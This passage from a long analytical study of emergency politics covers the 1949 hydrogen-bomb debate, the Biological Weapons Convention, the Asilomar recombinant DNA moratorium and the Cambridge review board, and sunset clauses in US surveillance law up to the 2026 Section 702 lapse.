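It is less convincing as a prediction. Saying that great powers failed to act together because they did not agree nearly restates the outcome, so the explanation depends mostly on the three variables, which are loose enough to fit many histories. Scholars also disagree about which cases succeeded. Sears counted nuclear non-proliferation and nuclear winter (the risk that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests) among the issues on which great powers reached some consensus. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) finds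 no successful macrosecuritization of nuclear weapons. The paper's explanation is that policymakers who work in a system of states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as permanent features of the world that no single decision could end.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The dissertation contrasts atomic energy with the Biological Weapons Convention, which states negotiated between 1968 and 1972. Britain proposed in 1968 that negotiators separate biological weapons from chemical ones, on which agreement was harder. In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up the American biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and the convention opened for signature the next year.

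Sears's variables explain this case better. The two superpowers were close to nuclear parity, relations were improving, and neither expected to lose its position by giving up biological weapons. Domestic opposition was also weaker. The American biological programme had no base of support comparable to that of the nuclear programme, and Nixon's staff listened to scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. Nixon's officials had also concluded that biological weapons were unreliable and added little for a country with a nuclear arsenal, while poorer states might find them attractive. The United States therefore gave up little by agreeing, so the case is weak evidence of what great powers will do when restraint requires sacrifice.

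The convention also differed from the Atomic Energy Act in restricting purposes rather than knowledge. Its first article, quoted in E-IR's *The Threat of Biological Weapons*, applies to biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective, preventive or other peaceful justification. A microbiologist could still study anthrax, publish the results and argue about them with colleagues, so most of the field stayed in ordinary politics.

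This made cheating easier to hide, and the treaty had no inspectors. In the early 1970s the Soviet government secretly began expanding its own programme on a huge scale, much of it behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after a defector had described it to the British.

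In a tribute to Nathan Sears, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention can count as a success when one of its main parties, the Soviet Union, went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. He suggests the limits on anti-ballistic missiles as a better example of great-power consensus. The objection is strong if success means that the danger fell. Sears's own definition requires a response sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger, and signatures alone are not evidence of that. The treaty still had some value, because it kept the American programme closed and gave other governments a rule they could accuse the Soviet Union of breaking. It entered into force in 1975 (FAS 2011) and still has no verification system.

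### Eight advisers and the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American officials and physicists wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then called the "super". It would draw most of its energy from fusion and could be hundreds or thousands of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington at the end of October, with Oppenheimer as chair.

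Their report began with engineering. The scientists did not know whether the weapon would work, and the material for it would come from reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for ordinary bombs. All eight opposed a crash programme, but they could not base their case on feasibility, because they gave the weapon a better than even chance of success within five years.

The committee objected on moral grounds because it saw no way to use the super without killing civilians on an enormous scale. An atomic bomb could, at least in theory, destroy a military target, but the super had no natural upper limit on its power. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever build it. They thought the United States could set an example by declining to proceed and put some limit on the totality of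 war. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they thought the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

In a separate statement, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", because using it was incompatible with the dignity of people who happened to live in an enemy country. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They believed the pledge would not need inspectors, since other countries could probably detect a test.

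This was value deliberation, because the advisers asked which ends a state may pursue even to protect itself, a question that national securitization normally excludes. They could also speak more freely than they might have in public. But their audience was only the five commissioners, a small group of senior officials and officers, and the congressional committee on atomic energy. The advisers saw this problem and recommended declassifying enough about the super for the government to make a public statement about it. The government kept their report secret until the 1970s.

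The public knew about the project because a senator had let slip its existence on television in November 1949, but not that the government's scientific advisers thought the weapon immoral. Three of the five commissioners also opposed going ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, several congressmen and the physicist Edward Teller pressed for it. Truman referred the matter to Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defence, Louis Johnson, who met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By the participants' accounts, he asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. He announced the same day that work on the weapon would continue.

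Public debate began after the decision. Within days, twelve physicists called on the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. When *Scientific American* printed a critical article by Hans Bethe that spring, the commission made the magazine cut it and burned 3,000 copies of the issue. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his advice on the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him. Later advisers could conclude that moral objections might be held against them even if made in private.

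Truman may still have been right about the Soviet Union. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design its hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Whether the secrecy was justified is a separate question, because it left only Truman and a handful of advisers to weigh the moral objection against the strategic argument, and most of those advisers had already accepted that Soviet capability settled the matter.

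### Why states kept the bomb

The early chance to avoid the arms race passed quickly, but that does not explain why nuclear weapons still exist eighty years later. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026) builds on Sears to explain how states adopted the bomb and why they cannot easily give it up.

Its first mechanism is the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people could easily change course but do not yet agree that they need to. By the time they agree, they have built armies, alliances and careers around the technology, and changing course has become hard. Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, makes a related argument about international regulation in general. Uncertainty keeps early rules weak. Cooperation becomes easier as the uncertainty fades, but by then states are locked into the rules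 they first agreed on.

The second mechanism is that deterrence seems to work most of the time. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but the eventual war far worse. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1% chance of failing in any year. A president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4% and benefits from the peace. Over a century, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Each generation can therefore take a gamble that looks reasonable and leave most of the risk to later generations, who then face the same choice.

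The author doubts that citizens calculate so coldly. Surveys during and since the Cold War suggest that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues found in 1986 that people thought of nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and one they could do nothing about, and both beliefs make it easy for politicians to put off acting.

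This explanation is persuasive because it does not depend on malicious actors or continuous alarm. Its weak point is the assumption that deterrence must eventually fail. Nobody knows the annual risk of failure, and it could fall. If states kept reducing it fast enough, the cumulative risk over all future years could stay well below certainty, but lock-in describes why states might not sustain that effort.

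Lewis-Jones adds a motive that does not depend on costs. He argues that states want ontological security as well as physical safety. Nuclear weapons have become part of how their owners understand themselves as great powers, so disarmament threatens that identity even where it would make them safer. He borrows the word "nuclearism" for this psychological, political and military dependence on the weapons. He also sees a weakness in the attachment, because critics can point out that a state that thinks of itself as decent or liberal is threatening to kill millions of civilians.

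Identity is hard to separate from interest here. A government that says it keeps the bomb to deter Russia, for example, may be giving its real reason. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990 as its rulers prepared to give up apartheid, which fits Lewis-Jones's account fairly well, but by then the country's strategic position had also improved. His account is most useful for explaining why governments seldom reconsider whether to keep the bomb.

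In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, Lewis-Jones describes deterrence as an emergency practice that now seems normal. States prepare every day to kill on a scale that was unthinkable before 1945, and voters hear of it as ordinary defence. He therefore distrusts campaigns that only try to desecuritize deterrence by making the weapons less legitimate. He would rather replace the whole system through a successful securitization on behalf of humanity, possibly with a world government that has a monopoly of nuclear force. This proposal faces Baruch's problem again, with higher stakes. Lewis-Jones acknowledges that any mistake would have effects everywhere and that success is unlikely. Elsewhere he concedes that states will accept such a change only if they think it serves their own national security.

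In *Post-nuclear worldmaking and counter-hegemony*, Vaughan (2024) finds that scholars have scarcely discussed what a disarmed world would or should look like. If so, eight decades of emergency have limited the options of people who were not free to speak and also narrowed what everyone else imagined.

### Three partial exits

Some of the 1946 act's controls lasted only until 1954, when Congress rewrote the law. The new Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and run reactors under licence, gave firms access to some restricted data, and allowed the government to share technology with other countries. The international safeguards that the 1946 act required had still not been established, and Congress stopped waiting for them. By then Britain and the Soviet Union had their own bombs and reactor programmes, so withholding industrial knowledge achieved less. American companies also wanted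 a market.

Civil nuclear power did return to normal politics. From the late 1960s, local residents, utilities and environmental groups fought over reactors in hearings and courtrooms, and arguments about cost ended many projects. States also bargained internationally, trading access to peaceful technology for promises not to build weapons. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* records a lasting dispute over whether that bargain, which the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees, has done more harm than good. But the 1954 act kept the born-secret rule, and in 1979 the government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

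The second exit began in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini turned out more than twice as powerful as planned and dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat. The boat's radio operator died that September. Scientists outside the weapons programme could measure the fallout themselves, so the government could not keep it secret as it could the design of a bomb. In St Louis, volunteers collected hundreds of thousands of children's baby teeth to track strontium-90, a radioactive substance that enters bones through milk. Testing became an election issue in 1956, thousands of scientists signed a petition against it, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

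Parents and doctors had forced a change in a field that governments treated as a matter of survival. They did it by turning part of that field into a question of public health, which supports Hansen's point that people leave the language of security by talking about something else. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after signing it than before. The treaty reduced the harm from fallout, but without fallout much of the public lost interest, and outsiders lost the evidence that had let them take part in the argument.

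A third opening came after the Cold War. In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, disclosed 204 secret American nuclear tests, along with figures on plutonium. She also acknowledged experiments in which government-funded researchers had exposed people to radiation, some without their informed consent. Congress had already begun to compensate some victims of testing, and a presidential committee then investigated the experiments. The disclosures led to an argument about values, specifically what a state may do to its own citizens in the name of defence. That argument came decades after most of the decisions, when many of the people affected were dead.

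The opening was also reversible. In the late 1990s, after fears of Chinese espionage at the weapons laboratories, Congress ordered officials to look for overlooked nuclear secrets in records already marked for release. The Obama administration published the number of American warheads in 2010, the first Trump administration stopped publishing it, and the Biden administration resumed.

All these exits from emergency treatment were at the edges of the field. People could see or measure the effects of electricity, fallout and old experiments without a security clearance, and groups outside the weapons programme had something to gain from a debate. Neither was true of the core (weapon design, targeting and the decision to use the bomb), which changed much less.

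### Secrecy, launch authority and arms control in 2026

The born-secret rule is still in the Atomic Energy Act in 2026. Information it covers stays secret indefinitely unless the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, declassifies it.

The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. This rule began after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission, and at the time it restrained the army. Once missiles could cross the world in half an hour, the same rule let one person start a nuclear war without asking Congress or the cabinet. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but no second official has a veto. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills requiring a declaration of war before any first use, but none has become law.

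Arms control has moved backwards. *Framing the Bomb* dates a "Third Nuclear Age" from 2019, when the treaty banning American and Russian intermediate-range missiles ended, and describes the period as one of collapsing agreements and rising tension between nuclear states. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready. Unlike the emergency powers over atomic energy, the treaty had an end date, and its terms allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021.

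## Recombinant DNA: restrictions were lifted, but the wider questions were left aside

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments on genes. Their request included a condition for lifting the restrictions, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had, but the act required an international agreement, which the Soviet Union could refuse. The biologists could meet their condition through their own research, and they lifted most of the restrictions within eight months.

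### A pause with a condition for ending it

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed that step. Fredrickson (1991) tells the story as an insider in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, having directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981.

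By 1973 a newly isolated enzyme had made joining DNA much easier, and biologists at a summer conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or viruses. Berg and his colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*,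 everyone observed the moratorium.

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what should follow. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without detailed rules, and the NIH biochemist Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. On the last morning Sydney Brenner, a British delegate, suggested a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and nearly everyone agreed. Only four or five people opposed the full statement, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, another signer of the letter. The next day an NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

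### Matching containment to risk

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* stated that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and described four levels of containment.

| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
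| Low | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to be appreciably more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | A significant potential for causing disease or disrupting ecosystems | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria and carriers that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | A potential for severe harm to workers or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and carriers |

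Some experiments remained off limits, including work with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or with toxin genes, and growing batches of more than ten litres of organisms able to make harmful products. The statement described its risk ratings as "interim assignments" that researchers would revise up or down as they learned more.

The weakened bacteria offered a way to resolve the dispute. If a microbe could not survive outside the laboratory, a spill would matter much less, and more experiments could go ahead in ordinary buildings. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama then bred such a strain of *E. coli*.

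The NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. They numbered the levels of physical containment P1 to P4 and added a separate scale for biological containment. The middle grade of that scale, EK-2, used a strain so weak that at most about one cell in a hundred million should keep the foreign DNA alive outside the laboratory. The rules bound institutions that took NIH money, but private companies could ignore them.

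### Why the NIH relaxed its rules

According to Fredrickson, the Asilomar agreements were not substantively relaxed until the end of 1978. The NIH then exempted several classes of experiment and lowered the containment level for many others. By 1981 it had exempted most work with K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and in 1982 it replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review. It considered making the rules voluntary, but kept them binding on the institutions it funded.

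Much of the evidence concerned K-12. Specialists in infectious disease who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the strain could not colonize a normal human gut and that a piece of foreign DNA would not turn it into an epidemic germ. That year biologists also discovered that stretches of non-coding DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot edit these out, so they usually cannot make the protein an animal gene encodes. NIH researchers also put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

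Some of this had already come up at Asilomar, where two British bacteriologists presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. In Fredrickson's account, the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb the evidence. It had little influence until more than two years later, after a meeting of people who knew about gut infections.

The historian Susan Wright was more critical in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argued that the experts at Falmouth and similar meetings had settled a narrow question, whether K-12 could start an epidemic, but had left others open, such as what a hormone-producing bacterium might do inside a laboratory worker. In her view, pressure from scientists and the new biotechnology industry explains the relaxation better than the evidence does. The feared harms did not appear over the following decades, which supports the decision itself.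 But Wright was asking why officials made it when they did, and the later safety record can't show whether they had good grounds or were lucky.

Her point about interests helps explain the contrast with atomic energy. The armed forces stood to lose money and influence if that emergency ended. Hardly anyone's career depended on keeping recombinant DNA restricted, and many people could gain from lifting the limits. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded Genentech in 1976.

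### A borderline case

The theory of securitization only partly fits the case of recombinant DNA. Scientists warned of a possible catastrophe and asked for an extraordinary measure, a moratorium, which an audience made up mostly of other scientists accepted. Time's *Doomsday* compared the moratorium to a few physicists' effort in 1939 to keep atomic data from Germany. But the biologists feared their own accidents rather than an enemy, they published their appeal in two journals, and no army took over their laboratories.

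The case is closer to riskification, Corry's term for managing a standing risk through precaution. The containment scale is almost a textbook example, because it applies safety margins to a whole field instead of defending against an opponent. Researchers could argue for moving an experiment from P3 to P2 without anyone questioning their loyalty.

The quick lifting of restrictions is therefore weak evidence that governments can easily end a real securitization. It is better evidence that emergency powers are not the only reason people put off questions about values, since they did so even here, with no enemy and little secrecy.

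### Subjects that the organizers left out

The conference was about the safety of experiments, and David Baltimore opened it by telling participants that it would not deal with biological weapons or with altering human beings. Both excluded subjects were topical. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. Scientists and theologians had been debating humanity's genetic future since the 1960s. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of these debates in Germany and the United States, finds that the researchers had quite different aims from those who wanted to improve the human stock, but the public often connected the two. A 1975 *New York Times* report on recombinant DNA referred to "armies of obedient slaves".

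The guest list also kept the discussion narrow. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote in the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they had limited attendance to get a frank discussion of the risks. They invited people who did recombinant DNA research or had special knowledge of its hazards, along with 21 journalists, who agreed to file nothing until the meeting ended. Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, recalled in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of five nonscientists invited. Ethical and legal concerns were one of the five subject areas, but the most memorable part of the lawyers' evening session was a warning about lawsuits. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Matthew Meselson, who had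 advised Nixon's staff on biological weapons, was absent. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* finds no trace of an invitation to him in his papers or Berg's.

At the close of the Asilomar conference, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. His government's secret biological weapons programme later used genetic engineering. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped the programme, but scientists missed a chance to ask how people with hostile aims might use their technique.

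Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, and Wright both held that the narrow agenda had lasting effects. Once the problem was defined as keeping microbes inside a laboratory, biologists became the natural people to solve it, and other worries seemed off the subject. *CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, extends the criticism to later policy. It describes the celebrated version of the meeting as a myth, "Asilomar-in-memory", and calls for deliberation about whose vision of the future a technology serves and who benefits. In a passage from *Taking responsibility* (2025) reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Hurlbut grants that scientific self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while, but argues that it has ended up producing distrust.

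Berg defended the agenda on the grounds that the meeting had three and a half days and an urgent problem. The scientists had raised the question of accidents themselves, and researchers were waiting to know whether they could work. Gene therapy and genetic screening were still far off, and he expected society to deal with them as they became imminent. This is a good defence of the agenda, but it is weak as a plan for later. A conference that tried to settle the future of the human species would probably have settled nothing, and 150 molecular biologists had no special authority to do so. But although an advisory committee was set up to revise the containment rules, nobody named a date, a forum or a person responsible for reopening the wider questions, which were left until somebody noticed that they had become pressing.

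### The citizens of Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and a local weekly published an alarming article. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot. He readily called public hearings and told reporters that something could crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that after the second hearing, on 7 July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also asked for a review board.

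The city manager, James Sullivan, chose its members. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained that he rejected a board of supporters and opponents because each side would spend its time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted he could find any without a settled view. He appointed nine residents, including a nurse who was also a social worker, a nun who worked for a hospital board, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a specialist in infectious diseases, and Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University. The health commissioner was to chair the board, but the board that eventually reported had eight members and was chaired by Daniel Hayes, the former mayor.

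Few of the board members knew any molecular biology. Cambridge Day describes them meeting twice a week for four months and running their sessions like a jury. They heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, deliberated for another 25 hours, and reached a unanimous verdict. In January 1977 they recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions, mainly that all P3 experiments use at least an EK-2 host. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, reported praise for the board from both George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Meselson, who supported it. Meselson's one reservation was that the rules would be safe enough for P4 work. The council made the recommendations law in February.

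The board deliberated openly during an alarm, and this worked rather well. It could not hide its evidence, both sides could question the other's experts, and the moratorium gave members time without delaying the decision indefinitely. They ended a restriction and added safeguards, an outcome that the more excited people on either side had not asked for.

The ordinance also affected research in a way Vellucci had not intended. The city extended it to commercial work in 1981, and companies came anyway. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the most restrictive biosafety ordinance in the country helped anchor the industry there. Scheffler, in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, similarly finds that local rules enabled commercial biotechnology in greater Boston. Firms that knew the rules could build laboratories without fearing a sudden ban, although having Harvard and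 MIT nearby was surely an attraction too. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that David Clem, a councillor at the time of the hearings, became one of the main developers of the biotech district.

Sullivan had asked the board a narrow question, whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. Its report did take a position on one matter of principle, that scientists may not impose risks on the public for the sake of knowledge unless informed citizens are willing to accept them. But nobody asked members such as the nurse and the engineer whether people should redesign living things, or for what purpose, though a group that could master plasmids in four months could presumably have discussed that too.

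### Whether anyone took up the postponed questions

Some people did raise the wider questions, but not because the restrictions had been lifted. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium engineered by Ananda Chakrabarty, an Asilomar participant. Three religious leaders then wrote to President Carter to ask who was considering the larger issues. In 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics reported that heritable changes to humans and attempts to enhance normal abilities needed careful thought in advance, and that federal oversight did not cover such questions.

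The government handed much of the follow-up to the NIH committee that had overseen containment. The committee reviewed gene therapy proposals in public, which was an improvement, but in 1985 it announced that it would not for the moment consider changes that a patient's children could inherit. The sociologist John Evans argued in *Playing God?* (2002) that bioethics commissions had narrowed the debate. Theologians and others had been arguing over which goals humanity should pursue, while the commissions increasingly took goals such as safety and individual choice for granted and asked how best to achieve them. If he is right, the new institutions kept the discussion public but left out much of what value deliberation requires.

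The wider questions returned with CRISPR, a much easier way of editing genes. *Trust in Science*, a study of the call for a ban on editing human embryos for reproduction, notes that events closely followed the 1970s pattern of informal talks, a published appeal and then a conference. Baltimore and Berg both signed an appeal in 2015, and Baltimore chaired the international summit that December. This time the organizers put altering human beings at the centre of the agenda. The summit's statement said it would be irresponsible to proceed without both adequate safety and broad societal consensus.

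Nobody had worked out how to tell when a society had reached consensus. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies set out strict conditions for possible trials but did not require prior consensus. The next year, while deliberation was still under way, He Jiankui, a researcher in China, announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

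Britain did better with a related technique, mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty DNA found outside the cell nucleus and inherited from the mother. The regulator consulted the public, and Parliament debated the ethics before voting to allow it in 2015. Britain already had a licensing authority for embryo research, and the law required a vote, so people had a forum in which to debate a specific decision.

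In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for four days to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference and discuss the future of biotechnology. The historian Luis Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy organized the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. This time the programme included biological weapons. By then the technology had spread to laboratories and companies around the world, no moratorium was in force, and the participants had no authority to impose one.

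The long delay may be partly because experiments can settle only one of the two sets of questions. Researchers can test whether a bacterium survives in the gut, and a committee can lower a containment level based on the result, but no experiment will establish whether parents should choose their children's genes. The biologists confined themselves to questions that evidence could answer, which made their restrictions easier to lift but meant that lifting them left the wider questions unanswered.

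## Emergency powers with expiry dates: counter-terrorism after 2001 and COVID-19 after 2020

Unlike the Asilomar biologists, who could lift their restrictions after further research, governments facing terrorism or an epidemic can rarely run an experiment to learn when to stop. Legislators therefore often write an expiry date into the law. Such a sunset clause repeals a law, or part of one, on a set day unless the legislature votes to keep it. Supporters hope that the deadline will prevent emergency measures from continuing by default after the alarm has passed, and that legislators will use it to review evidence they lacked when they passed the law in a hurry.

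The United States Congress wrote sunset clauses into its counter-terrorism laws after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The British Parliament wrote one into the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Most of the British measures were gone within two years, while most of the American ones became permanent. The design of the expiry dates explains little of this difference.

### The Patriot Act's sixteen temporary sections

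Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks, with one senator voting against it. The act made it easier for the FBI to tap phones, search homes and obtain records. Sixteen of its sections were due to expire on 31 December 2005. *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* records that, as that date approached, the independent commission that investigated the attacks thought "a full and informed debate" on the act would be healthy. The commission also wanted the executive to bear the burden of proving that each power it wished to keep made the country materially safer.

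Congress debated the renewal past the deadline. In December 2005 a group of senators blocked the renewal bill, on the day the *New York Times* revealed a secret programme of warrantless wiretapping. *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005 (H.R. 3199)* (Yeh and Doyle 2006) describes two stopgaps that moved the expiry date to 3 February and then to 10 March. The final act made 14 of the 16 temporary sections permanent. It also let people challenge some FBI demands in court, required a senior FBI official to approve requests for library records, and ordered audits. The first deadline therefore led to real bargaining and some safeguards, but it also ended with 14 temporary powers institutionalized and no longer subject to renewal.

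The other two sections were given a new expiry date at the end of 2009. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect who changes phones. Section 215 let the FBI obtain "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation, such as business records. A "lone wolf" provision from 2004, which covered foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group, had the same expiry date.

Congress then extended the three provisions by two months in a defence spending act, by a year, by three months, and finally by four years, to June 2015 (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). The four-year extension came less than a month after American forces killed Osama bin Laden.

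Members had little information when they cast these votes. Since 2006 the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance had interpreted section 215 as letting the National Security Agency (NSA) collect Americans' phone records in bulk, but the public did not know this. Senator Ron Wyden knew, and he warned in the 2011 debate that people would be angry when they found out how the government interpreted the law. Secrecy rules stopped him from explaining what he meant.

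The next deadline went differently because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked the programme to journalists in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, then found no case in which the bulk records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the statute did not authorize the programme. The three provisions lapsed on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection and extended the provisions to December 2019. The deadline made it hard for Congress to avoid acting once the leak had given members something to deliberate about.

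A short extension then carried the provisions to 15 March 2020. FPRI's *The FBI’s FISA Process Is Broken* (2020) records that the Senate voted the next day to extend them for another 77 days, but the House did not agree, and the provisions have not returned. According to *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020), a law firm's newsletter, their expiry was overlooked amid the legislation on COVID-19. The NSA had already abandoned its reduced phone-records programme in 2019, so the agencies probably had less reason to press for renewal. Liu notes that grandfather clauses also let them keep using the powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline. Two of the sixteen sections therefore eventually expired, more than fourteen years after the original date.

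### Section 702 and the lapse of 2026

Agencies have depended much more heavily on section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. It let them collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target, although a court approved the procedures once a year. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) puts the number of targets at nearly 350,000 a year. The agencies also collect these targets' communications with Americans, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's messages. For almost two decades, a bipartisan group of legislators has wanted the FBI to get court approval for such searches.

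Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that every renewal of Section 702 has set a new expiry date, and that Congress has generally used renewals to change the statute. In April 2024 an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Tech Policy Press' *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* records that the House then passed the renewal by 273 to 147. The renewal was for two years, which Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On* calls the shortest extension Congress had ever given the section. EFF, a digital rights group, had welcomed the short term because it gave Congress time to negotiate a warrant rule. Two years later, EFF complained that Congress had not continued that work.

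When the two years ran out, the two chambers voted on at least seven proposals in eight weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Five years, with some changes | House rejected it |
| 17 April | Eighteen months, unchanged | House blocked it |
| 17 April | Extension to 30 April | House passed it, and it became law |
| 29 April | Three years, with limited changes | House passed it, 235–191 |
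| 30 April | Forty-five days | House passed it, 261–111, and it became law |
| 5 June | Taking up the House's three-year bill | Senate refused, 47–52 |
| 11 June | Another short extension | House rejected it, 198–218 |

Privacy was only part of the argument. *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (Kim, 2026) reports that conservative Republicans with privacy concerns helped to defeat the first two proposals. According to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026), the House speaker tried to win them over by attaching a ban on a government digital currency to the three-year bill, although the Senate's leader had already said the Senate would not accept it. In June, Democrats refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence, IBTimes UK reports in *Trump Administration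 Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. President Trump later said he would oppose renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill.

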